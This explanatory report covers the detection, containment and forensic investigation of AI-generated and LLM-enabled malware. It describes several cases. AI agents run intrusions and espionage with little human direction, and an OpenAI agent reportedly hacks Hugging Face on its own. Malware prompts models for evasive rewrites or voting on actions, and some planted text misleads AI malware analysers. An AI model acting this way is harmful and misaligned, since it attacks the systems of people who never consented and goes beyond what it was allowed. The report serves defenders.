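# Detecting and containing AI-generated malware: identification, cutting off access, and forensic evidence

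## What AI-generated malware is and who can act against it

Malware is software made to harm, spy on or take over a computer without its owner's consent. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. People have written malware for decades, and since about 2023 some have used large language models to help write it. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text, including working computer code. Malware made with their help is loosely called "AI-generated malware". Defending against it means recognising it, cutting off whatever it depends on, and keeping evidence that an investigator or a court can use.

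Most people reach a language model through a model provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells or gives access to it. A program gets access with an API key, a secret string that identifies a paying account and that the provider can revoke. Anyone who has the key can use the account, so keys are worth stealing. *AI, Automation and Attacks*, by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that this theft could cost the keys' owners millions of dollars.

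With an open-weight model, there may be no account. The developer has published the model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy that no provider can switch off. An agent is a language model connected to tools. Software around the model carries out the commands it produces and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task is finished or something stops it.

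### Three things under one name

AI-written malware is malware whose code a language model wrote, wholly or partly, before release. Several research groups classify the ransomware FunkSec as AI-written. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) counted seven builds of it from the first six days of January 2025, a pace that suggests but does not prove that a model helped write them. Once released, such malware can run without a model. It needs only a computer that will execute it and, if it relies on remote instructions, a working command-and-control channel, the link through which an attacker sends instructions to compromised machines. Closing the author's model account may therefore delay the next version, but it does not affect copies already in circulation.

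LLM-enabled malware queries a large language model for commands, code or decisions while it runs. The Hacker News (2025) calls it "LLM-embedded malware". Most attackers rely on commercial models, so the program has to carry an identifiable key and its prompts, as Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains. For the attack to continue, the infected machine must reach the provider, the key must stay valid, and the model must keep answering. If any of these fails, the program can't do the work that depends on the model.

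Attackers can reduce that dependence. Dongaonkar's *AI Meets Ransomware* describes PromptLock, a ransomware program that sends its prompts to an open-weight model from OpenAI, so defenders need to find and stop the machine running the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists a credential stealer that uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer, and so relies on the victim's own access to a model.

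An agent-run intrusion is a break-in in which an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps with little or no human direction. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) reports the security company Sysdig's finding that, in the JadePuffer case of July 2026, an agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data without human direction. Such an operation depends on more parts than a single program does: a model, a computer that runs the agent software, a connection to the target, and usually a channel to the human behind it.

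Some of those parts are easy to replace. Unit 42 traced one hacking campaign to a Chinese-speaking operator who ran an agent on the DeepSeek model and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. The operator had also configured several other models, so losing one account would not necessarily have ended the campaign. The case also shows that "agent-run" is a matter of degree. The agent found targets and launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

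The categories overlap. An agent can write a piece of malware during an intrusion, and that program may then run for months without using a model. Much of what is called "AI malware" also fits none of the three categories. When Unit 42 collected 405 samples for its August survey, it deliberately included programs whose only link to AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename. A total for "AI malware" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kinds of programs were counted.

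### One attack, four parties

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a program that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine. Google named it PROMPTSTEAL; Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported it as LAMEHUG. The program looked like an image generator, but in the background it sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model that it reached through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Google thinks the tokens used to access the model were probably stolen. The model returned one-line Windows commands, which the program ran without checking them, to collect information about the computer and copy documents into a single folder. The program then sent both to a server the attackers controlled.

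On its own machines, the victim's security team could see a new program, a burst of inventory commands, documents accumulating in one place, and two outbound connections. Security software collects records of such activity, called telemetry. The connection to Hugging Face would not have stood out in an organisation with software developers. The team also could not tell from its own network who else had the same infection.

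The model's host, by contrast, could read the requests, see which token and network address they came from, and compare them across every infected machine. But it could not see whether anyone ran the commands, and the requests alone did not prove an attack, because an IT administrator might well make similar ones. If the token was stolen, the account was in another victim's name.

The company hosting the server that received the documents could also see the server's traffic and who was renting it. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* found the address, username and password for one such server inside a sample of the malware, so a victim who recovered the program would have known which hosting company to contact. Only the police can make an arrest, but they would have started with none of this information and depend on what the others report or hand over.

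| Party | Can see | Can cut off | Can preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's security team | Programs, commands, files and connections on its own machines | Infected machines, breached accounts, outbound traffic | The malware, copies of disks and memory, telemetry |
| Model provider | Prompts and answers, the key and account behind them, network addresses | The key, the account, the model's answers | Prompt logs (records of what a user or program asked and what the model answered), sign-up and payment records |
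| Cloud host | The server's customer and traffic; its contents where law and contract allow | The server and its network connection | Disk copies, connection logs, billing records |
| Police | Whatever the others report or must disclose | Servers and domains, by seizure; suspects, by arrest | Seized equipment and records, under a documented chain of custody |

Incident response has long involved outside companies. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note that a service provider may notice an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across customers. They advise organisations to set out by contract what the provider may do on their behalf. That works when the provider's customer is the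 victim. In the PROMPTSTEAL case, the host's customer was either the attacker or someone the attacker had stolen from, and the organisation losing its documents may have had no relationship with the host. In that case, no contract would have obliged the host, which held the prompts, to warn that organisation.

### Signatures, behaviour and false alarms

Security software recognises malware mainly in two ways. Signature detection compares a file with patterns from known samples, such as a fingerprint of the whole file or a distinctive run of bytes inside it. It is fast and its matches are rarely wrong, but it misses anything new. Behavioural detection flags a program by what it does. FunkSec, for example, turned off Windows' built-in antivirus protection and deleted the system's backup copies of files, according to Unit 42, and few legitimate programs do both. Analysts can also run a suspect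 file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can safely watch what it does.

Language models pose a particular problem for signature-based detection. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk by two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, argues that traditional signatures fail when a model generates the malicious code at run time, because the file on disk does not contain that code. Malware could also evade signatures by constantly rewriting itself. One experimental program that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined contained a prompt for Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour, though Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

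Behavioural detection can produce false positives, which are alarms about something harmless. How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of all items examined that are malicious. Suppose a company's software checks a million program launches a day, of which ten are malicious, and it catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones a day, so only about one alert in a hundred will be real. The problem is familiar enough that Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to filter events automatically before people review them, and to tune their monitoring until both false alarms and misses fall to a tolerable level.

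Model providers face the same problem with prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacker linked to China posing as a contestant in a security competition, and noted that the same questions from a real contestant would have been innocent. A provider that blocks every such question also blocks students and professional security testers.

### The usual order of response

When an alarm is real, the response normally moves from detection to containment, removal and recovery. Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing the incident from spreading, for instance by quarantining a file or moving an infected computer to an isolated network. Removal, which they call eradication, means deleting the malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the intruder in. During recovery, responders restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, set new passwords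 and check that nothing malicious has survived.

The 2012 edition of NIST's incident response guide described response as a cycle, with preparation before the incident and a review after it. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team could usually finish responding within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition (Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3) treats response as part of everyday risk management. Of its six headings, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Teams apply lessons to all six as soon as they learn them.

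Fast containment limits the damage but ends the chance to watch the attacker, a conflict that matters a great deal for AI-enabled attacks. Some organisations let an intruder continue inside a sandbox to gather more evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment can be dangerous and that organisations should discuss the plan with their legal department first. They note that most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution and that teams may not need formal chain-of-custody procedures every time. They still count all collected incident data as evidence and want teams to preserve its integrity and origin.

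### From demonstration to live attack

The earliest known LLM-enabled malware is probably MalTerminal, a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware code on request. SentinelOne's researchers made it public in 2025, but TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports that they concluded it was written before late 2023, because it relied on an API endpoint that OpenAI retired then. Nobody has found evidence that it was used in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a testing tool.

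Geller (2025) recounts in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that for the next two years, researchers mostly found hackers using AI to improve phishing messages, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation.

Attackers then began using AI agents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The cases reported in 2026 involved even less human work. JadePuffer was reported in July, and on 16 November Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had run what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that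 the system combined commercial models with locally hosted ones. Sysdig and Google both claim a first, but Google's claim covers an additional stage because the attackers it describes had automated the search for software flaws as well as the break-in. Agents have also broken into systems without a criminal operator, as when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer.

Defenders disagree about where to focus. One view is that they should watch what programs do on a machine, regardless of who or what wrote them. Another is that they should hunt for the keys and prompts a program has to carry if it calls a model. A third is that model providers should act, because they can see the misuse in their own logs and close the accounts behind it. Others would give control to the companies that run the computers, because every model and every attacker's server needs hardware. Investigators also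 want someone to save the logs and disks before anyone cuts the attacker off.

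## The view that defenders should watch behaviour, whoever wrote the code

Ransomware has to encrypt files, and a password stealer has to read the place where the browser keeps passwords, no matter who wrote the code. Security software can watch for those actions. Andy Piazza, senior director of threat intelligence at Unit 42, gives the strongest argument for this approach, which is that the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on how that computer works, not on the technology the attacker uses. A model can produce a new program in seconds, but on a Windows machine that program must still go through Windows to open a file or delete a backup.

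The approach also needs little help from outside the victim's organisation. A security team doesn't have to prove that a model wrote the code or get logs from the model's provider. In principle, it works against LLM-enabled malware too. PROMPTSTEAL got its commands from a model, but security software could still record what those commands did.

### From file to alarm

Security products usually examine a file in the order that *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes. They first check it against blocklists and signatures, then use machine-learning models to examine its contents without running it. Most files get a verdict by this point. If a file doesn't, the product lets it run when the user opens it, and behavioural detection monitors what happens. This is the last line of defence. If the program is malicious, the infection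 is already under way, and the product has to stop it and repair the damage.

Sandbox detonation means running the suspect file in a sandbox and recording its actions in order, including the files it opens, the other programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Analysts then judge the record, which researchers call a trace, or software classifies it using written rules or a trained model. The method is thorough but slow. Kaya and colleagues note that no product can delay every program on an employee's computer until a sandbox finishes, so the verdict may arrive after the program has already run. Malware can also check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing if it finds them. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier estimates that between 40% and 80% of malware does this.

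Endpoint analytics applies the same idea to the machines people use, which the industry calls endpoints. A small monitor on each machine records what programs do as they run, and a detector uses that record to score how likely each program is to be malicious. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the product raises an alarm or kills the program. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed malware.

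Because the monitoring program reports to a central system, the product can also check how common something is across the organisation. This matters most for code signing. A software publisher can digitally sign a program, using a certificate that an outside authority issues after checking that the company exists. The signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. Security products still tend to treat signed files more leniently. Checking how rare a signer is partly solves this problem. Nearly every Windows machine in a company runs software signed by Microsoft, so a program whose signer appears on only two machines deserves a closer look.

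Attackers buy code-signing certificates. When Unit 42 investigated a wave of fake PDF editors, calendars and similar tools, it found more than 4,000 files signed by 81 organisations. One group had used 34 certificates, at an estimated cost of over $10,000. Each new shell company starts out as a rare signer, which helps defenders, but small, honest software firms also start out as rare signers.

### Measuring disorder in a file

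Entropy analysis looks for compressed or encrypted content, where malicious code may be hidden. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i, the entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over i = 0 to 255,

where values that never occur contribute nothing. A file that repeats a single byte scores 0. A file split equally between two values scores 1. If all 256 values are equally common, each pᵢ is 1/256 and H reaches its maximum of 8. English text usually scores between 4 and 5, because a few letters and the space make up most of it.

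Compression raises the score because it shrinks a file by removing such regularities. Encryption also raises it, because the output of a good cipher should look random to anyone without the key, and random bytes are spread almost evenly. A "packed" program, which stores its real code in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it when it runs, therefore scores close to 8. ZIP files, photographs and most software installers do too, so a high score can support a suspicion but can't confirm it.

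### Unit 42's survey of 405 samples

The main evidence for the behavioural view comes from Unit 42's August 2026 study. The team collected 405 distinct files from WildFire reports (WildFire is Palo Alto Networks' sandbox service), VirusTotal (a site where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus products to scan), and published research. A file qualified if AI was a working part of the malware, part of how it reached victims, or only part of its branding.

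The team then searched for those files in two sets of Palo Alto Networks' customer records. Data from Cortex XDR, the company's endpoint product, covered December 2024 to June 2025 and excluded test accounts. Records of files that customers' firewalls and endpoints had sent to WildFire covered June 2024 to June 2025. Twelve of the 405 files (3%) had appeared on customers' endpoints, where all twelve set off alerts, and about 15 to 20 had appeared in the WildFire records.

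Unit 42 sorts the remaining 97% into three groups but doesn't give a count for each. The largest group is demonstrations and research code. Many of these programs could attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody can withdraw money from. Another group came from organisations testing their own defences, which often uploaded the same file several times during business hours. The rest was conventional malware labelled with the name of an AI company or product.

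The twelve files that reached customers belong to five families, and their links to AI vary a great deal.

| Family | Files | Link to AI, according to Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several research groups think a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app | 1 | Labelled a "trojanized AI application", with no AI function described |
| Oyster, a backdoor inside a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | A general remark that attackers use AI to write code for this stage of an attack |
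| Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information | 1 | Earlier reports of an AI-enabled chain of infection |
| A fake component of the security product 360 Total Security | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files contains eight, the number needed to reach twelve.

Unit 42 concludes from these results that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs. It writes, "The AI component does not evade detection."

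### What happened with Recipe Lister

Recipe Lister was by far the most widespread of the twelve, reaching more than 50 organisations and producing over 9,600 alerts. It was an installer for a recipe-finding app, with a valid signature from a company called Global Tech Allies Ltd. It also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to send instructions to the computer.

According to Unit 42, the file's digital signature at first kept the file-scanning stage from flagging it. The file then raised suspicion because few machines in the affected organisations had software from that signer and because its entropy was 0.999970. Unit 42 gives no formula, but if the figure is a fraction of the maximum, it equals about 7.9998 bits per byte. The file went to the sandbox, and WildFire's verdict then triggered the block. Unit 42 reports that the program never ran successfully on a protected machine.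 The certificate has since been revoked.

A security blogger analysed the same file in June 2025. According to security5magics' *TamperedChef* (2025), the app fetched recipe text containing invisible characters, converted them into data and tried to decrypt the result with a key stored in the program. Successful decryption would apparently have produced instructions to run, but every attempt failed during at least an hour of observation. The recipes worked, the PDF downloads were clean, and nothing malicious happened. The only visible oddity was that the program kept running after its window closed. The blogger suspected that whoever controlled the server could "flip a switch" once enough people had installed the app.

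That makes Recipe Lister an awkward example for the behavioural view. While the app was waiting for instructions, there was little behaviour to detect, and the two signals that Unit 42 credits to "behavioral analytics" are properties of the file rather than actions it took. The entropy score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the blogger found a compressed archive inside the installer, and a legitimate app packaged the same way would score nearly as high. The rare signer was probably the better clue. Unit 42 does not say what decisive evidence WildFire observed.

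Waiting is a common tactic in this family of malware. Unit 42 separately investigated such apps and found that they stay dormant for weeks or months before fetching anything harmful, and that some go unreported for months or years. None of this requires AI, which supports the claim that authorship matters little, but it also shows that people can defeat behavioural detection just by delaying the harmful behaviour.

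### How much the twelve alerts prove

The study's customer data ends in June 2025, fourteen months before publication. Google identified PROMPTSTEAL that June, and JadePuffer came about a year later. The cut-off also affects the 97% figure, because any file created after June 2025 could not appear in the customer data, even if it later reached someone. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 files are that recent.

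The way Unit 42 gathered the files matters even more for the detection rate. All of its sources consist of files that someone had already found suspicious or interesting. Malware that nobody had noticed could not enter the sample, so detecting all twelve doesn't show how much malware goes undetected. It is also unclear how many alerts came after the file was already on a blocklist, when a simple signature would have been enough.

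Twelve files would be too few even if they were a random sample. A product that missed 22% of such malware would still catch all twelve about one time in twenty. Eight of the files are versions of the same ransomware, so it is fairer to count five families. A product could then miss 45% and still have the same chance of a perfect score.

Palo Alto Networks has data only from its own customers, which are organisations that pay for protection. The data leaves out home users and small firms without such protection, as well as most targets of state espionage. The company was also reporting on its own products.

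The broad inclusion rule has a different problem, which is that it can cover malware that does nothing dependent on AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* points out that this was true of the fake 360 Total Security component. *AI Malware*, by the security company Recorded Future, uses a narrower definition that covers only software whose core development or operation depends on generative AI. By that definition, FunkSec is the only one of the five families with a good claim to be called AI malware, and that claim rests on the judgement that a model helped to write it. Unit 42 does not describe any of the twelve as querying a model while running.

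The claim that "the AI component does not evade detection" is therefore well supported for one family of AI-written ransomware, and plausible for AI-written malware in general, because such a program is ordinary code by the time it reaches a victim. The study offers almost no evidence about LLM-enabled malware. An earlier Unit 42 investigation found a case that tests the claim more directly. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises it as a program that used a model to judge whether its surroundings were safe before it installed anything harmful. The AI component's only purpose was to avoid detection, though it may have done so no better than the sandbox checks that malware authors have written by hand for years. The other sample in that investigation had a connection to GPT-3.5 that did not work.

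### More variants, weaker signatures

Critics of the behavioural view accept that malware must still act, but they point out that detection relies heavily on signatures, which AI weakens. A fingerprint of one FunkSec build won't match the next, and a script that a model writes for a single victim has no known fingerprint to match because nobody has seen it before. If that script runs through PowerShell, a command tool built into Windows, the program running it carries Microsoft's own digital signature. A plain-text script also has low entropy, so behaviour is the only signal left of those described above.

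Supporters of this view reply that attackers have always altered their files to escape signatures, which is why vendors added behavioural detection. According to Unit 42, the makers of the fake productivity apps rebuilt them every week to every month to avoid signature detection. New builds usually keep the old behaviour, as FunkSec's largely did. Defenders can also use automation. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a sandbox's report on a malicious file, picks out the suspicious actions and turns them into a detection rule for other files. Some of the rules raised far too many false alarms, so the system can't use every rule the model writes.

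This view depends on behavioural detection being good enough to replace signatures, and the evidence for that is less encouraging. Kaya and colleagues tested three machine-learning methods that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox experiments while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. They then used about a million traces from real computers, covering 26,000 programs that an antivirus company's earlier checks had failed to classify. On these traces, at the same false-alarm rate, detectors trained in sandboxes caught about 17% of the malware. Training on data from real machines raised that to 49%, and further improvements raised it to 52%.

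Part of the fall came from harder samples, since easy cases never reach the behavioural stage. Allowing for that alone cut the sandbox-trained detectors from 95% to about 60%. Much of the rest came from differences between sandboxes and real computers. Related malware produces nearly identical traces in a sandbox but varied ones outside it. The detectors had also learned to treat very short traces as a sign of malware, because evasive programs quit early in a sandbox, but that pattern disappears on real computers.

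These were research models, and commercial products combine such models with other signals, such as signer rarity. Still, the results show why it matters how many files get past signatures. Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive, the early stages stop 980, and behavioural detection catches 49% of the remaining 20. About ten get through. If rapid rewriting lets 100 files past the early stages and nothing else changes, about 51 get through, five times as many, although none of them behaves in a new way. AI can therefore help more malware escape detection without making any single program stealthier.

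Piazza acknowledges that if AI lets attackers work faster or at greater scale, organisations that rely mainly on detection and response may not keep up. Unit 42 therefore advises putting more effort into prevention and not assuming that analysts can handle many more alerts.

### What independent laboratories found in 2026

Commercial products do much better in public tests than the research models did on real machines. *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, covers 16 products. Each product let through between zero and nine of 200 live attacks, most of which came from malicious web addresses. In a separate test with 1,000 recent malware files, the laboratory had each product scan the files and then ran whatever the scan had missed, so that behavioural detection could still catch it. Protection rates ranged from 96% to 100%. *Independent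 Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), also by AV-Comparatives, reports that by July, when the number of live attacks had reached 400, three products had stopped 99.8% of them.

These scores are consistent with the findings of Kaya and colleagues. The laboratory measured every stage together on a general mix of malware, while Kaya and colleagues looked only at what one company's early stages had failed to settle. The laboratory also let vendors choose their own settings, and CrowdStrike set its product to "Extra Aggressive". Stricter detection can also mean more false alarms. Elastic missed none of the 1,000 files but raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on software not commonly used in business. Microsoft missed seven files and raised at most five false alarms.

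Palo Alto Networks was not among the 16, but its Cortex XDR Pro earned a certificate in May from a different test. AV-Comparatives (2026) switched off blocking and checked what each product reported during a 14-stage attack. The laboratory names only the products that pass, so the failure rate is unknown. Palo Alto Networks had also withdrawn from the 2025 round of a well-known evaluation run by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The company said it wanted to use its engineering and testing resources elsewhere, and noted that Cortex XDR had detected 100% of the techniques in the two previous rounds (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). SecurityWeek quoted a warning that vendors who advertise 100% are probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a contest.

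A product can also detect an attack without stopping it. *Cyberattacks* (Selinger, 2026) describes a test by the German laboratory AV-TEST in which attackers misuse AutoIt, a legitimate Windows automation tool that also appeared in the Oyster infection. AV-TEST follows ten attacks to see whether a product that misses the first step, or detects it without blocking it, can still protect the system later. Unit 42's headline figure of twelve out of twelve counts alerts, although the company says its products also blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

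Most of these tests provide little evidence about AI specifically. The summary in AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) describes a mix of well-established attack techniques and threats then circulating online, and AV-Comparatives' spring results don't separate AI-written files from others. The closest to a direct test began in May 2026. Eleven of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), adds that the laboratory ran 50 multi-stage attacks, built some of them with AI assistance, and gave its top certification to products that scored at least 92%. That score combines all the attacks, so it can't show whether the AI-assisted ones were harder to stop.

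## The view that defenders should hunt for the model a program calls

LLM-enabled malware has to carry a prompt, the address of a model service and, usually, a key. Most malware needs none of these, so researchers can search for them without knowing what else the program does. SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, and Talos, Cisco's threat research group, have each built a search method on this idea.

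This approach recovers some of the detection ability that signatures lose, because the prompt is usually fixed text inside the program even when the model's replies vary. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, call this hunting for "prompts as code". A prompt can also be easier to interpret than a fragment of machine code, because its writer had to explain the task in ordinary language.

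The address of a model service alone proves little, since thousands of harmless programs contact the same services. The same API key in two files suggests a common origin, although several criminals may be using one stolen key. The prompt is usually the best evidence of what the program is for.

### How SentinelLABS found MalTerminal

The researchers first looked for keys, using rules written in YARA, a language for describing patterns of text or bytes for a scanner to find in files. Model providers give their keys recognisable formats. OpenAI's, for instance, contain the company's name in Base64, a way of writing data with only letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded name is eight characters long, and there are 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible strings of that length, so it almost never appears in a file by accident.

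SentinelLABS ran these rules over a year's worth of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. The rules had found real keys, but most of the files were harmless, typically programs in which a developer had left a key by mistake. A program that contains a key therefore probably uses a model, but the key is very weak evidence that the program is malicious.

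According to Cyber Security News, the team narrowed the results by concentrating on files with several keys, because a malware author may include spares in case one stops working. They also searched for text structured like a prompt, extracted it and had a language model score how malicious it seemed. Combining these methods led them to MalTerminal.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 7,000 files are malicious, and that the classifier's scoring catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Analysts then have about 200 files to read instead of 7,000, and 63 of those are malicious. This is a good result for researchers who can take weeks over the files, but being wrong two times in three would exhaust a security team that had to respond to every alert at once.

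MalTerminal is a Python program packaged as a Windows executable. Besides ransomware, it can have GPT-4 write a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's computer back to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. The researchers also found related scripts, including some with the same kind of menu. Others, called FalconShield, used GPT to judge whether a piece of code was malicious. Security Affairs calls these scanners "brittle". Their presence is at least as consistent with a research or testing project as with a criminal one.

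The hunt also found many tools that are harder to classify. They included an assistant for network security testers, a benchmark for simulated attacks, an agent that searched for information about people, and a tool that added security flaws to code. Some of these have legitimate users. A prompt can show that a program is meant to break into computers, but not whether the person running it has the owner's permission.

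SentinelLABS could also search only files that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, and Unit 42's survey has the same limitation. A program that a state used against a handful of targets might never appear there. The team described LLM-enabled malware as limited and largely experimental, and expected attackers to adapt to such hunts.

### What PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX asked a model to do

Ukraine's computer emergency team reported PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*), two months before SentinelLABS presented its results. PROMPTSTEAL is so far the best-documented case of LLM-enabled malware in a live operation. It informed the method of hunting for keys, but was not discovered that way.

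The program's prompts were fixed text, so an analyst with a copy of it could see that it targeted Office, PDF and text files without having any of the model's replies. PolySwarm notes that the attackers packaged the program with PyInstaller, which bundles a Python script with everything it needs to run. PyInstaller normally compresses the script, so an analyst would normally have to unpack the file before searching it for readable text.

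PROMPTFLUX, the experimental program mentioned earlier, asked Gemini in a prompt to rewrite its source code every hour. It is written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, and Google found that it carried a fixed key for Gemini. The prompt requested code that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise, and only code, so that the program could use the answer directly. Even if the rewriting had worked, each new version would still have needed a key and a way to ask Gemini for the next one, and defenders could have searched for those.

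A connection to a model doesn't prove that the model contributes anything. In March 2026, Unit 42 described an information stealer whose connection to GPT-3.5 did not work. According to a summary on daily.dev, the program prompted the model for the names of techniques for avoiding detection, logged the names and never carried out any of the techniques. Unit 42 called this "AI theater", according to Securitricks. A search for keys and prompts would correctly flag this program as malware, but the result would mislead anyone using it to measure attackers' progress with AI.

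### CAIRN and the malware that takes a vote

In September 2026, Talos released a broader version of the method as a free toolkit, described in *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026). It searches metadata, meaning what other tools have already recorded about a file, including readable text extracted from it, its behaviour in a sandbox and the labels antivirus products have given it. Researchers don't have to download or run the malware, so they can search faster and cover more files.

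CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates. Some match the addresses of model services or Python scripts that use common AI libraries. Others match software that runs an open-weight model on the infected machine, because a program with a local model may not need a key. Another matches the commands that agents use to operate tools, when these appear alongside terms associated with attacks.

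The toolkit then applies YARA rules and sorts the files into three tiers. Tier 1 means only that AI-related text is present, which is no more incriminating than a leaked key. Tier 2 requires a combination of traces suggesting that the program uses AI when it runs. Tier 3 is for files that match a confirmed, named malware family. CAIRN can also draw a graph linking files that share a domain, a model provider, an uploader or an import hash (a fingerprint of the outside functions a program uses).

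Text shared by two programs can show how a technique spreads, but it doesn't necessarily show that the same person wrote both. One of the filters looks for text that malware authors include to mislead AI systems that analyse malware. Markovic reports that Talos traced one such technique to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers.

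CAIRN's definition of AI-integrated malware includes malware that attacks AI systems or steals credentials for them, as well as malware that calls a model, so a total from CAIRN would not be a count of LLM-enabled malware alone.

Talos's first published find from the project was CLOSEDQUORUM, a 16.4-megabyte Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It gets instructions by querying up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, instead of waiting for an attacker's server to send them (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). To Talos's knowledge, it is the first publicly documented Windows program to hand over command and control in this way.

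The program asks each model in turn to choose an action from a fixed menu, and the action with the most votes wins. The models can vote to steal data, inject code into another program, or make the malware survive a restart. The sample that Talos analysed also offered an option to move to other machines, but it had no code to do so. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that DeepSeek decides ties. If all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice therefore wins whenever at least one other model agrees with it.

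That makes the vote a weak check on any one model's judgement. Its main benefit is probably redundancy, because the program can still reach a decision if one provider refuses or doesn't respond. If every provider fails, the program waits and tries again.

Talos worked out the voting process from the code but never saw all of it run. The publicly distributed version contains placeholder keys and a dummy address for sending data out, although the developer built real credentials into development versions. Talos has not confirmed any use in an attack. But traces in the file connect the developer to posts on criminal forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards, so the program looks less like a research demonstration than MalTerminal does.

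The placeholders also help explain why Talos searches for more than keys. A rule that matches only the format of genuine keys could miss the public version of CLOSEDQUORUM, but a search for the addresses of model services could still find it.

Yet Fetterman's advice on catching CLOSEDQUORUM is close to the behavioural view, because it treats connections to models as useful evidence that is suspicious only alongside other behaviour. Many legitimate programs contact DeepSeek, Gemini or Mistral, so blocking those services' addresses would also block those programs. Far fewer contact several such services while also reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles passwords, or injecting code into other programs.

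Two more finds in October 2026 suggest that LLM-enabled malware is moving beyond demonstrations. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos observed a command-and-control framework with built-in AI in real use. Two days later, Talos described VOLTA, which steals credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to profile the victims and rank their most valuable assets. VOLTA also deletes itself, so a victim may no longer have a copy of the file to search for prompts and keys.

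### Watching for connections to models

A security team can look for malware's connection to a model even when it doesn't have the malware file. Before a program contacts a service, it normally looks up the service's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Encryption hides the prompt from anyone watching the network, but the team can usually log the lookup and which program made it.

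CraftedSignal (2024), a feed of detection rules, lists 35 domain names belonging to model services and flags lookups of them by programs in unusual places, such as temporary folders. Another rule covers scripting engines. The reasoning is that browsers, code editors and approved AI tools contact models all the time, while a program that has just appeared in a temporary folder rarely has a good reason to. Some machines, such as file servers, may have no reason to contact a model. CraftedSignal advises analysts who receive an alert to find out which program launched the one that made the lookup.

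The feed rates these alerts as medium severity, which seems about right because a developer testing a script can easily trigger one. The rules also depend on someone keeping the list of services up to date, and on malware running as a recognisably separate program. CLOSEDQUORUM's options include hiding code inside another process, and the log might then show a lookup by a program that the team trusts.

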